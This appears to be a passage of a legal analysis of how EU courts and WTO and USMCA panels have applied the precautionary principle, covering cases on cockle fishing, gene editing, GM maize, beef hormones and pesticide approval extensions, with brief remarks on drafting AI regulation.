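The legal scholar Giulia Claudia Leonelli doubts that courts can do much to enforce precaution. Leonelli argues that precaution is mainly about whether an uncertain risk is worth running, which is a political judgment. Authorities have discretion over how much uncertainty justifies action, how much protection to aim for, and whether a particular risk is too high for that level of protection. If courts reviewed all of this closely, claimants could challenge almost any decision short of a ban. Courts therefore intervene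 only where both the danger and the uncertainty are very great, which Leonelli calls a "quantitative threshold".

The paraquat case met the threshold, but France's challenge to a 2008 Commission regulation did not. The regulation relaxed controls on a group of brain diseases in sheep and goats. France argued that too much remained unknown about whether the diseases could pass to people, but the court repeatedly described the risks as low or very low and upheld the regulation.

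Leonelli also points out that the evidence tends to favour the defenders of an approval. A company challenging a ban can often rely on a favourable risk assessment, whereas a group challenging an approval has to rely on gaps in scientific knowledge and persuade the judges that those gaps matter.

Discussing *Blaise*, Leonelli argues that the serious problems lay in how authorities applied the regulation. National authorities, short of staff and money, relied too heavily on the EU's assessment of the active substance when they approved the mixtures that farmers spray. A court reviewing the regulation's validity cannot correct this.

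Leonelli's argument is convincing where an authority has examined the evidence properly and then accepted a risk that others would refuse, but less convincing where the authority has not examined the evidence properly. In the paraquat case, the judges could see, without deciding how much risk Europeans should tolerate, that the Commission had left most of the proposed uses unexamined. Claimants can also attack poor practice by challenging individual approvals, as an environmental group did with some success in a case about the insecticide cypermethrin, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2025.

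Such challenges are easier to win when the claimant can rely on a specific legal test as well as the general principle. In the paraquat case, that test was the exposure limit, and in *Blaise* it was the rule against harmful effects. But a specific test can also restrict what the principle can do, as three further cases show.

### Waddenzee: no reasonable scientific doubt

Two conservation associations challenged the licences for the 1999 and 2000 seasons of mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area in the Netherlands. They argued that the fishing permanently damaged the seabed and deprived oystercatchers and eider ducks of food. The Dutch rules already closed some areas to cockle boats and, in years when food was scarce, reserved enough cockles and mussels to meet 60% of the birds' average food needs.

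The legal test in the Court of Justice's *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), better known as *Waddenzee*, came from Article 6(3) of the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive. A project "likely to have a significant effect" on a protected site must undergo an assessment. The authorities may then approve the project "only after having ascertained" that it will not harm the site's integrity.

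Article 6(3) does not mention precaution. Dutch policy did, but it gave conservation the benefit of the doubt only where the best available information left "obvious doubt" that significant harm was absent. Most of the studies did not clearly show such harm, which favoured the fishing companies. The Dutch Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the absence of obvious doubt was enough to grant a licence.

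The Court set a much stricter standard. According to InforMEA, it held that authorities may approve a project only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harmful effects. The Court treated the precautionary principle as part of Article 6(3), so authorities must refuse permission if they are in doubt. The fishing companies now needed studies that removed reasonable doubt, rather than studies that merely failed to show harm.

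This standard is close to the text. "Ascertained" already suggests near certainty, and the word "reasonable" arguably made the test milder, since no study can exclude every conceivable effect on a seabed.

The Court departed further from the ordinary meaning when it interpreted "likely". Relying on the precautionary principle, it held that a project needs an assessment unless objective information excludes the risk of a significant effect. This extended the directive's assessment requirement to risks that few people would call "likely", such as a one-in-ten chance of damage.

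The Court also held that mechanical fishing that had gone on for years could count as a new project each time the authorities issued an annual licence. An established activity therefore had to pass the same test as a new one, a point that India's "status quo" test had left unclear.

*Waddenzee* allowed challengers to use precaution against an authority's decision, because a national court can check whether the authority stayed within the limits that Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive places on its discretion. Under Article 6(4), a project that fails the Article 6(3) test may still go ahead for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" if there is no alternative and the state takes compensatory measures. Legislators can more easily accept a strict test if they also specify when a project may proceed despite failing it.

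### Gene editing: an exemption and a recital

The EU's 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) requires a risk assessment before anyone plants a genetically modified crop. It exempts crops made by "mutagenesis", which means causing mutations in a plant's own DNA without inserting genes from another species. When legislators wrote the directive, breeders usually did this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Newer gene-editing methods let breeders change a chosen part of the DNA. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups argued that the exemption should not cover these newer methods.

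Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in the case (an independent adviser who gives the Court an opinion before it rules), disagreed. He found no support in the directive's text, history or structure for separating old mutagenesis from new, and wrote that precaution could not justify "rewriting the provisions of the legal text". He also thought nobody had identified a risk specific enough for the principle to apply. Leonelli calls this second argument circular, because exempt crops do not undergo the assessments that might reveal such a risk.

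In July 2018 the Court of Justice sided with the farmers' union. *Is the recent ruling by the CJEU indicative of an irrational fear* explains that the Court considered the exemption unclear about which techniques legislators had meant to exclude, and that it read exemptions strictly. The Court then turned to recital 17 in the directive's preamble, which says the exempt techniques have conventional uses and "a long safety record". It ruled that only mutagenesis techniques that meet this description are exempt (Bocken, 2021). It added that a wider exemption would fail to respect the precautionary principle.

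The Court thus used a recital to add a condition to an operative provision. There is a good argument for this, since the same legislators wrote the recital and could hardly have judged the safety of methods that breeders had not yet developed. But the annex containing the exemption already had one express condition, on the use of certain kinds of recombinant DNA, and the legislators could have added another there on a technique's age or safety record. The Court's argument was stronger than Bobek's on the exemption's purpose but weaker on its wording.

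Many scientists scorned the decision. EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that some called it "catastrophic" or "absurd", and quotes Professor Jansson, who was growing a gene-edited cabbage, as saying, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO."

In response, the Commission proposed a separate regulation in July 2023 for plants made with new genomic techniques, and Parliament and Council negotiators provisionally agreed on it in December 2025. Their text exempts plants from most GMO requirements if the genetic changes could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding, and keeps an authorisation procedure for the rest. It amends the law expressly, sorting plants into defined categories so that their treatment no longer depends on the meaning of "mutagenesis". Yet the Court's interpretation had stood for more than seven years by the time the negotiators agreed.

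### Fidenato: an "evident" and "serious" risk

The Commission authorised MON 810, a genetically modified maize, in 1998. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for an emergency ban on its cultivation and submitted studies from two Italian research institutes. The Commission replied in May that it saw no urgency, but asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to examine the studies. Italy imposed its own ban in July. In September, EFSA reported that the Italian documents contained no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer, and two others with growing the maize in breach of the ban.

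Under Article 34 of the EU's 2003 regulation on genetically modified food and feed, authorities "shall" use the emergency procedures to take measures where it is "evident" that an authorised product is "likely to constitute a serious risk" to health or the environment.

The other provision was Article 7 of the General Food Law of 2002, in which EU legislators defined the precautionary principle for food. If an assessment identifies "the possibility of harmful effects on health" but scientific uncertainty persists, authorities "may" adopt provisional measures until they have more information. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time. The definition was partly meant to restrain governments. According to a recital, countries had invoked precaution in ways that created barriers to trade, so the EU needed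 a uniform basis for it.

Article 34 requires action once a demanding test is met, while Article 7 allows action, but does not require it, on an easier test. The Italian court asked whether a country could use the emergency procedure when only the easier test was met.

In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that Article 7 states a general principle of food law, but held that the principle does not allow anyone to disregard or alter the conditions of Article 34, "in particular by relaxing them". It interpreted "evident" and "serious" as requiring a significant risk that "clearly jeopardises" health or the environment. A government must establish the risk with new evidence based on reliable data, and a purely hypothetical risk is not enough, as in *Pfizer*.

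The Court also explained why EU law has two thresholds. Article 34 applies to products that have already been through an authorisation procedure, whereas Article 7 covers all food, including products that never needed authorisation. It makes sense to require stronger evidence to overturn a safety assessment than to act where there has been no assessment.

The precautionary principle still had a limited role. The Court accepted that the principle should inform how judges read the procedural conditions for national emergency measures, and held that a country may keep or renew such measures until the EU makes a decision. The EU had made no decision on the Italian ban, although the Commission should have put the matter to a committee within ten working days. But Italy still had to meet the conditions of Article 34, and EFSA's report made that difficult.

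### Why one text yielded and another held

The three disputes compare as follows.

| | Habitats Directive, Article 6(3) | GMO directive, mutagenesis exemption | GM food regulation, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in dispute | "Likely to have a significant effect"; "ascertained that it will not adversely affect" the site | "Mutagenesis", in a list of exempt techniques | "Evident" that a product is "likely to constitute a serious risk" |
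| Precautionary reading | Approve only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains | Exempt only techniques with a long safety record | Allow an emergency ban on a possibility of harm |
| Other support in the text | "Only after" | Recital 17 | None in Article 34; an easier trigger in Article 7 of the General Food Law |
| Consequence of the reading | More assessments and fewer permits | Risk assessment for newer techniques | National bans on an authorised product |
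| Result | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

The Court set a much lower threshold for "likely" in the Habitats Directive than in Article 34. In *Waddenzee*, an effect was likely if nobody could exclude it, whereas in *Fidenato* a risk had to be clear and well supported. One reason is that Article 34 also requires the risk to be "evident", and a risk is not evident merely because nobody has excluded it. The consequences also differ, since a "likely" effect under the Habitats Directive leads at first only to an assessment, while a "likely" risk under Article 34 leads to emergency measures against a product that has already passed an assessment.

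The words "significant" and "serious" affected the results less. Each sets a minimum severity, and the Court kept both requirements. The main disputes were over how certain the authorities had to be, a point the drafters of Article 34 had expressly addressed.

The Court could interpret the mutagenesis exemption narrowly because the word "mutagenesis" leaves open whether it covers only the techniques of 2001 or later ones too. The recital, also written by the legislators, offered an answer. If the annex had exempted "mutagenesis by any technique, whenever developed", the Court could hardly have reached the same result by interpretation. It would have had to decide whether the exemption was invalid.

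The rule of thumb from these cases is that the precautionary principle can settle an open question or reinforce a strict provision, but cannot relax a condition that legislators have stated precisely. The rule is less clear-cut in practice, because judges must first decide whether a question is open. Bobek, who was Advocate General in both the gene-editing case and *Fidenato*, thought in each that the principle could not override the legislators' text, but the Court agreed with him only in *Fidenato*.

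Another explanation for *Fidenato* is that the Court wanted to protect common EU rules. Legal scholar Geert van Calster attributes the outcome to pre-emption, meaning that once the EU has authorised a crop, member states have less freedom to act on their own. The Court stated that the assessment of a serious risk must ultimately rest with the EU institutions. In the other two cases, the stricter reading applied throughout the EU, so it did not threaten common rules. Pre-emption therefore explains all three results about as well as the wording does, but the two explanations overlap because legislators limited national freedom partly through the wording of Article 34.

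Drafters should plan for the *Fidenato* result. Suppose an AI statute has a general article on precaution, but lets a regulator withdraw an approved system only where it is "evident" that the system poses a "serious risk". An EU court would probably not use the general article to lower that threshold. If legislators want the regulator to act on a plausible but unproven danger, they should write that standard into the withdrawal power.

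### The same maize, with no evidence required

Italy eventually obtained a lawful ban on MON 810 because EU legislators changed the law. In 2015 they gave member states six months, from April to October, to ask to exclude all or part of their territory from an existing authorisation for growing a GMO. A state did not have to give a reason. If the company holding the authorisation did not object within 30 days, the exclusion took effect. Many member states, including Italy, used this procedure against MON 810.

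An Italian farmer planted the maize despite the ban, and the authorities ordered him to destroy it and fined him. His challenge reached the Court of Justice, again under the name *Fidenato*. The Court's press release, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation* (2026), reports that it upheld both the procedure and the Italian ban. The judges considered proportionality, discrimination, the free movement of goods and the freedom to conduct a business. They did not decide the case on precaution, because the law no longer required Italy to show any risk. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Joined Cases C-364/24 and C-393/24 / Judgment*, the ruling also allows national penalties for breaking the ban.

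Geraci's *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market* describes the change as a move away from a "science-centric" model, with member states free to ban cultivation for compelling political, social or economic reasons. Under the ruling, however, a state needs compelling grounds only if the company objects. If the company stays silent, the state needs no grounds, and the Court relied heavily on this tacit consent when it upheld the procedure.

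In 2026 the Court accepted bans on the same maize in some member states but not others, once legislators had provided for this. That weakens the idea that it was simply protecting uniform EU rules in 2017. The ruling does not prove that wording decided the earlier case, since the Court gives EU legislators wide discretion and the company's consent had removed much of the conflict. But a precise amendment gave Italy the ban it could not get by invoking the precautionary principle, without any new evidence that the maize was dangerous.

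## Permissive wording: the Cartagena Protocol before trade tribunals

The precautionary clauses of the Cartagena Protocol, Articles 10(6) and 11(8), allow an importing country to act on incomplete evidence but do not require it to, so a country cannot breach them by allowing an import. Even if the Protocol allows a country to refuse genetically modified maize, the country may still owe the exporting country a scientific justification under a trade treaty. The best-known disputes over such refusals arose under trade treaties, before panels with no mandate to enforce the Protocol.

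### What the Protocol lets an importer decide

Article 10(6) of the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) lets a country decide on an import despite scientific uncertainty, but the country must follow a procedure. After receiving notice of a shipment of modified seed, it has 270 days to respond. It may approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the deadline "by a defined period of time", so it cannot wait indefinitely.

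Decisions about seed must also follow a risk assessment that meets Article 15 and Annex III. The annex partly fills the gap that negotiators left in Article 10(6) when they deleted "scientific consensus". Under Annex III, a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. When experts disagree, an importing country and an exporter can both cite this provision, because disagreement proves neither safety nor danger.

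The Protocol is stricter once an assessment has identified a risk. Under Article 16(2), measures based on the assessment "shall be imposed to the extent necessary" to prevent adverse effects in the importing country. This wording creates a duty and perhaps also a limit, because an exporter could object to a measure that goes further than necessary. The importing country has discretion mainly where the evidence is insufficient.

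Article 11 leaves more to national law for grain that people or animals will eat. A country may decide under its own regulatory framework if that framework is consistent with the Protocol's objective. The article mentions an Annex III assessment only for developing countries and economies in transition that have no such framework and declare that they will follow the Protocol's procedure.

### Two recitals about other treaties

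The Protocol's preamble ends with two statements that are hard to reconcile. The first is that the Protocol must not be read as changing a party's "rights and obligations" under existing agreements. Lawyers call this a savings clause because it preserves other law. The second is that the savings clause "is not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

Suppose two countries belong to both the Protocol and the World Trade Organization (WTO), and one refuses the other's seed on evidence that WTO law would not accept. The exporter can cite the savings clause to argue that its WTO rights are unchanged. The importer can answer that its freedom under Article 10(6) is not subordinate to those rights. Under the Vienna Convention, the later treaty normally prevails between countries that have joined both, unless it specifies that it is subject to the earlier one. The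 two recitals make it hard for either country to rely on that rule.

The most sensible reading is that interpreters should look for a way to comply with both treaties. Another recital supports this by recognising that trade and environment agreements "should be mutually supportive". But the preamble does not settle what happens when a country cannot comply with both, and the negotiators probably could not have agreed on an answer.

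Two operative provisions are clearer. Article 2(4) lets a country go beyond the Protocol's level of protection only "in accordance with that Party's other obligations under international law". Article 26 lets it consider socio-economic effects on similar terms. Article 10(6) has no such phrase, so an importer could argue that the drafters limited the other two freedoms but not this one. That argument is good between two parties to the Protocol, but it would not have helped in the disputes below because the exporting countries had not joined.

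### Article 5.7: a temporary exception

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers rules that protect human, animal and plant health from dangers such as pests, diseases and food contaminants. Article 2.2 forbids members to maintain such rules "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 provides. Article 5.1 requires members to base the rules on a risk assessment.

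Prevost (2005) explains the purpose of Article 5.7 with the example of insects that officials suddenly discover in a harbour. The officials cannot wait for the results of tests on a shipment, because the insects might spread in the meantime. Article 5.7 lets them act immediately if they meet four conditions:

- Relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, for example because nobody knows whether the shipment carries the pest.
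- The measure must rest on available pertinent information, such as the insects found on the quay.
- The country must seek the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment, here by testing samples.
- It must review the measure within a reasonable time, and should lift the quarantine if the samples are clean.

In 1999 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, held that a country must meet all four conditions. Japan lost that case over testing imported fruit for a moth because it had not sought the extra information or reviewed its rule in time.

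| | Cartagena Articles 10(6) and 11(8) | SPS Article 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lack of certainty about the extent of potential adverse effects, due to insufficient information | Insufficient relevant scientific evidence |
| Permitted response | "A decision, as appropriate" on the import | A provisional measure based on available pertinent information |
| Duty to seek more evidence | None in the clauses | On the country that imposes the measure |
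| Review | The importer may reopen any decision; for seed, it must also answer an exporter's request for review | The country must review the measure within a reasonable time |

The triggers look similar, and both are narrower than "lack of full scientific certainty" in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. In 2003 the Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 applies when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. Japan had restricted American apples because of fire blight, a plant disease that scientists had studied extensively. The evidence allowed an adequate risk assessment, so Japan could not use Article 5.7, whatever doubts remained.

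The Article 5.7 test differs from the EU's test in *Pfizer*, under which a regulator may be unable to restrict an additive that nobody has studied. Under Article 5.7, the lack of studies helps the regulator, as long as some pertinent information points to a danger. The regulator runs into difficulty later, when there are many studies and it still doubts them.

The Appellate Body eased that difficulty in WTO's *United States* (2008), a later dispute about hormones in beef. It held that evidence once considered sufficient can become insufficient if new research calls it into question, and that an international standard does not prevent a country from using Article 5.7 if it wants more protection. Regulators who invoke the article must still explain what they do not know and why it matters, rather than just point out that science is never certain.

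### Hormones in beef

The European Communities, as the EU was then known in the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained. Europe argued that the precautionary principle was a rule of customary international law, or at least a general principle of law, and that its ban satisfied the duty to assess risk. It explicitly chose not to invoke Article 5.7, perhaps because it wanted a permanent ban and the article covers only provisional ones.

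In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body called it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide on the precautionary principle's status. It said the principle "finds reflection" in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, and also in members' right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide. It added that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments often act cautiously where people could suffer irreversible harm, such as death. But the principle does not by itself excuse a measure that breaks the agreement, and without "a clear textual directive" it does not override the duty to assess risk.

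The duty was less rigid than European critics feared, because the Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. Europe lost because its studies addressed the general danger of the hormones but did not assess the specific risk from residues in the meat of treated cattle.

The standard of review also mattered. Europe had asked for "deferential reasonableness", under which a panel would accept a government's factual findings if they were reasonable. The Appellate Body refused because the SPS Agreement contains no such standard, and instead required an "objective assessment of the facts", which lies between repeating the government's investigation and deferring to it completely. The EU court in *Pfizer* looked only for manifest errors. A government that defends the same kind of ban in both places can therefore expect closer scrutiny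 at the WTO, even if both tribunals understand precaution in the same way.

### Why the Biotech panel set the Protocol aside

In August 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina asked the WTO for a panel on Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops, in the dispute usually called *EC-Biotech*. According to a paper hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States was concerned that Europe's delays had encouraged developing countries to restrict modified crops too.

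Europe argued that the panel should interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the Cartagena Protocol. It relied on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, under which an interpreter must take into account relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The WTO panel rejected this argument in four steps:

1. A treaty such as the Protocol is a rule of international law, as Europe said.
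2. "The parties" means all the parties to the treaty that the panel has to interpret, which here meant every member of the WTO.
3. The Protocol did not bind every member. Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it, and the United States had not even signed.
4. The panel therefore had no duty to take the Protocol into account.

For the second step, the panel noted that other articles of the Vienna Convention refer to "one or more parties" or "the parties to a dispute" where they mean fewer than all the parties. It also doubted that a state would accept a rule that let treaties it had rejected change the meaning of treaties it had joined. The timing did not help Europe either, since the Protocol entered into force thirteen days after the WTO established the panel.

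The panel left open a second way to use a treaty that does not bind everyone, as evidence of what a word ordinarily means, much like a dictionary. The Appellate Body had used environmental treaties this way in an earlier case about shrimp, when it decided that "exhaustible natural resources" include living things. But a panel may ignore such a treaty if it finds the treaty uninformative. This panel considered the provisions Europe had listed and found it unnecessary to rely on them, observing that Europe had not explained their relevance.

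Europe also argued that precaution was a general principle of international law. Such principles bind all states, so this would have removed the membership problem. The United States replied that precaution could not be a general principle because it had no single agreed formulation. The panel noted that no international court had yet recognised precaution as general or customary law, and that most treaties containing it were environmental. Like the Appellate Body in 1998, it declined to decide. The International Court of Justice did not settle the matter in 2025 either, so a panel could still avoid the question today.

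### What the panel did decide

The panel found that Europe had operated a general moratorium on approving modified crops from June 1999 to August 2003. According to InforMEA, nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the Commission or both had prevented approvals through action or inaction. The US trade representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, records that Europe had "categorically denied" that the moratorium existed. This denial made it hard for Europe to defend the moratorium as a precaution.

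The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay final approvals, and held that it had caused "undue delay". The panel did not require Europe to show that the moratorium rested on a risk assessment. In *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, the Global Farmer Network, a farmers' advocacy group, counts undue delays for 24 of the 27 products at issue.

The panel found that precaution did not excuse the delay. It accepted that regulators may examine applications cautiously, but reasoned that the duty to avoid undue delay would mean nothing if a perceived need for caution could postpone decisions indefinitely. A regulator with doubts could refuse an application, or approve it for a limited time or on conditions.

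The other main finding concerned nine bans by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg on crops that the EU had already approved. The EU's scientific committees had assessed these crops and confirmed their conclusions after considering the national governments' objections. The panel held that the bans were not based on risk assessments. It also held that Article 5.7 did not justify them, because the committees' work showed that the evidence was sufficient for an assessment.

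The Biotech panel's approach to the burden of proof favoured governments that rely on precaution. The panel described Article 5.7 as a qualified right, so the complaining country must show that the government failed one of the four conditions. Lang (2008) instead follows the Appellate Body in calling the article an "exemption", which suggests that the government must prove it qualifies. Oliva (2006) examines whether the ruling made Article 5.7 an autonomous right. The panel's approach did not help the six governments, but it could matter where the evidence on one of the conditions is evenly balanced.

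The ruling was narrower than much of the publicity suggested. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that the WTO did not address whether modified crops are safe. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* (2006), a campaigning group's analysis of the interim report, concluded that countries could still adopt strict biosafety laws and reject applications, and that the panel had faulted Europe only for not applying its own rules properly. That is right about the moratorium but understates the ruling on the national bans, which the panel faulted for lacking a scientific basis.

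### Criticisms of the Biotech reasoning

The panel's definition of "the parties" has drawn the most criticism. The WTO had about 150 members, and hardly any other treaty bound all of them. Under the panel's reading, the more members a treaty has, the fewer other treaties can be used to interpret it, although Article 31(3)(c) is meant to keep international law coherent. A study group of the International Law Commission made this objection in 2006 and warned that large treaties would become isolated from the rest of international law.

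The panel's defenders can reply that the broad definition made no difference to the result. None of the three complainants had joined the Protocol, so Europe would still have lost if "the parties" had meant only the parties to the dispute. Europe could have won only under a rule that lets a treaty affect countries that refused to join it, and the panel was right to reject such a rule. The panel also expressly left open what should happen when a treaty binds all the disputing countries but not every WTO member.

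This reply justifies the panel's result better than it justifies the panel's reasoning. If the panel could have decided the case on the narrower ground, it had little need to announce the broader one, which later respondents must now contend with. The Appellate Body was more careful in a 2011 dispute over Airbus subsidies. It referred to a balance between a member's individual obligations and the consistent interpretation of WTO law, without endorsing either reading of "the parties".

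Critics could object that the dictionary approach lets panels choose the treaties they like, but in this case Europe had not explained which words of the SPS Agreement the Protocol would clarify. Europe could have argued that Article 10(6) of the Protocol shows how governments understood insufficient scientific information in 2000, and used that to interpret "insufficient" in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. A panel might have accepted this, although the complainants could have replied that Article 10(6) was a negotiated compromise and so poor evidence of ordinary meaning.

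Islam (2021), in *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization*, makes a more basic criticism, that the SPS Agreement itself treats scientific evidence as conclusive and ignores the inherent limits of science. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends the Appellate Body's handling of most of these issues as "rather sensitive", but questions its standards for sufficient evidence and appropriate risk assessment, which may impair members' right to choose their own level of protection. The defence is fair to the hormones ruling, which allowed for minority opinions, but the fire blight case better supports the reservation. A country that wants very little risk may reasonably find evidence inadequate that would satisfy a more tolerant country, and a test based only on whether an assessment is possible takes little account of that.

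### Mexico's maize

In February 2023 Mexico's president issued a decree that banned genetically modified maize in dough and tortillas and told agencies to replace it gradually in animal feed and other processed food. The United States challenged both measures under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), a regional trade treaty with its own chapter on food safety and plant health. Christian Häberli, the Swiss official who chaired the panel, had also chaired the Biotech panel, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *WTO Ruling On EU GMO Laws Delayed*.

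The USMCA resembles the SPS Agreement on the points that mattered. A party must base its measures on relevant international standards or on an appropriate risk assessment. It may adopt a provisional measure when scientific evidence is insufficient, but must then seek more information, complete a risk assessment and review the measure. The USMCA states the duty to complete an assessment more explicitly than Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement does.

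Mexico relied on precaution together with facts about Mexican diets and farming. Mexicans eat much more maize than people in most countries, and with little processing, so Mexico argued that safety studies done elsewhere could not settle the question. It also wanted to protect native maize varieties from modified genes and protect the Indigenous communities that grow them. These are serious arguments, and a risk assessment ought to examine the point about diet.

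The panel issued its final report on 20 December 2024. The United States won all seven of its claims, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. The panel found that Mexico had not based the measures on international standards or on a suitable risk assessment. Mexico had collected much scientific literature about possible harms, but had not evaluated the risk to its own consumers as the agreement required. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through an updated assessment.

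Mexico's tortilla ban did not fit the exception for provisional measures well. The decree set no end date for the ban, and Mexican regulators had already approved dozens of modified maize varieties as safe to eat. As with the European national bans, these approvals made it hard to argue that the evidence was insufficient.

Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but said the government would respect it, Opportimes reports. In February 2025 Mexico declared the challenged measures without effect. The United States had exported $5.6 billion of maize to Mexico the year before, according to USTR. In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to require that maize grown in the country be free of this kind of genetic modification. The panel had ruled on the use of modified maize in food and feed, not on planting, so Mexico complied by dropping its restrictions on what Mexicans eat and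 could still protect its native varieties in the fields.

### Did the wording or the forum decide?

The forum determined which precautionary clause applied. WTO and USMCA panels decide whether a government has broken a trade agreement, and the exporting countries in these disputes had not joined the Protocol. The Protocol's wording would also have been an obstacle to relying on it in any forum. Article 3 defines an import as a movement from one party to another, so American maize is not an "import" under Articles 10 and 11. Article 24 covers trade with countries outside the Protocol, but requires only that it be consistent with the Protocol's objective.

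If the trade agreements had contained the Protocol's clauses instead of their own, the European moratorium would probably still have failed. Article 10 allows a country to approve, refuse, ask for information or set a new deadline, and Europe had done none of these for the delayed applications as a group. The national bans on growing modified crops would also have been hard to defend, because Article 15 requires a risk assessment.

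Mexico would have done much better under the Cartagena Protocol, because Article 11 lets a country decide on food imports under its own regulatory framework and does not generally require an Annex III assessment. The hormones ban would also have had a better chance, since Europe could have invoked a clause like Article 10(6) without presenting a permanent ban as provisional. The difference in wording therefore explains the hormones and maize cases fairly well. It matters less in *EC-Biotech*, because Europe's conduct would have been hard to defend under either text.

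Hill, Johnston and Sendashonga (2004), in *Risk Assessment and Precaution in the Biosafety Protocol*, thought much of the disagreement over modified organisms arose because people did not understand the basic steps of risk assessment. The later record partly supports this view. Europe in the hormones case and Mexico in the maize case both had scientific material, but neither had completed an assessment of the specific risk it cited. A better assessment might have saved either measure without any change in the law.

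None of these rulings changed the meaning of Articles 10(6) and 11(8), because the panels did not interpret the permission they contain. The cases did show that this permission gives little protection against claims by exporters outside the Protocol. The fire blight case narrowed Article 5.7 by separating insufficient evidence from uncertainty, while the Biotech panel and the 2008 ruling widened it a little.

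A national AI statute could run into the same problem. For example, it might let a regulator block a foreign company's AI system as potentially dangerous until the company hands over its source code. The USMCA forbids its members to demand source code as a condition of importing or selling software, with an exception that lets regulators obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection. Writing "may take precautionary measures" into the statute would not change the treaty. Legislators would have to design the power to fit the exception, or persuade their trade negotiators to widen it.

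## How agencies apply precaution between court rulings

Courts and trade panels review few of the decisions that agencies make under a precautionary clause. An agency's routines can change what the clause requires even if no official announces a new reading. When an agency openly reverses its policy, as US agencies sometimes do after an election, opponents have a decision to challenge. Routines are harder to challenge because they consist of many small decisions that each look unremarkable.

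Between 2023 and 2025, for example, the EU courts ruled on three such routines under the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation (Regulation 1107/2009). The Commission kept extending approvals that were about to expire. It also renewed an insecticide's approval by relying on safety measures that nobody had shown to be workable. National governments used emergency powers to allow pesticides that the EU had banned.

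### The approval cycle

The Commission approves active substances, the ingredients that kill weeds, insects or fungi, and member states then authorise the products that contain them. The precautionary principle, on which Article 1(4) bases the regulation, works in practice mainly through expiry dates. A first approval lasts at most 10 years and a renewal at most 15, or seven for a "candidate for substitution", a substance the EU wants to replace. After that the substance loses its approval unless its producer shows again that it is safe.

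The producer must apply for renewal at least three years before the approval expires. One member state, the rapporteur, drafts an assessment. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, collects comments on the draft and publishes a conclusion. The Commission then puts a proposal to a committee of the member states. According to the General Court's *Pollinis France v European Commission* (2025), the rules set a deadline for every stage except the Commission's final decision.

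A renewal requires a finding that, for at least one representative use of one product, the evidence has "established" that the product has no harmful effect on health and no unacceptable effect on the environment "in realistic conditions of use".

Under Article 17, if an approval is likely to expire before the Commission decides, "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant", the Commission must postpone the expiry "for a period sufficient to examine the application".

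### Extensions, a year at a time

The fungicide boscalid had a ten-year approval due to end in July 2018. Its producer applied for renewal in June 2015, but Slovakia, as rapporteur, and France did not publish their draft assessment until November 2018. In August 2019 EFSA asked the producer for more information on 122 points. The Commission extended the approval by a year every year from 2018 to 2022. A sixth extension moved the expiry date to April 2026, more than 17 years after the original approval began.

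Three environmental associations challenged extensions of this kind. EU law lets such groups ask the Commission to review its own decision and, if it refuses, sue over the refusal. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled for all three, annulling the Commission's refusals but not the extensions themselves. The counts in the table come from the press release *Plant protection products* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

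| Substance | Extension challenged | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Boscalid (fungicide) | Fifth, May 2022 | Sixth extension, to April 2026 |
| Dimoxystrobin (fungicide) | Sixth, November 2021 | Approval not renewed in 2023 |
| Glyphosate (weedkiller) | Fourth, December 2022 | Renewed in 2023, to December 2033 |

Sources count the extensions slightly differently. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), which brought the dimoxystrobin case, calls that extension the seventh. In *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), the General Court describes only three extensions for glyphosate, probably because it does not count an earlier change of the expiry date from 2012 to 2015.

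The Commission mainly argued that Article 17 does not limit how often it may extend an approval. It also thought several short extensions were better than one long one. Because the decision on safety came later, it thought the precautionary principle required only that each extension be as short as possible. A one-year extension should make officials look at the file again sooner than a five-year one. But the Commission had given 50 substances the same extra year without explaining why, so there was little sign that anyone had looked at each file.

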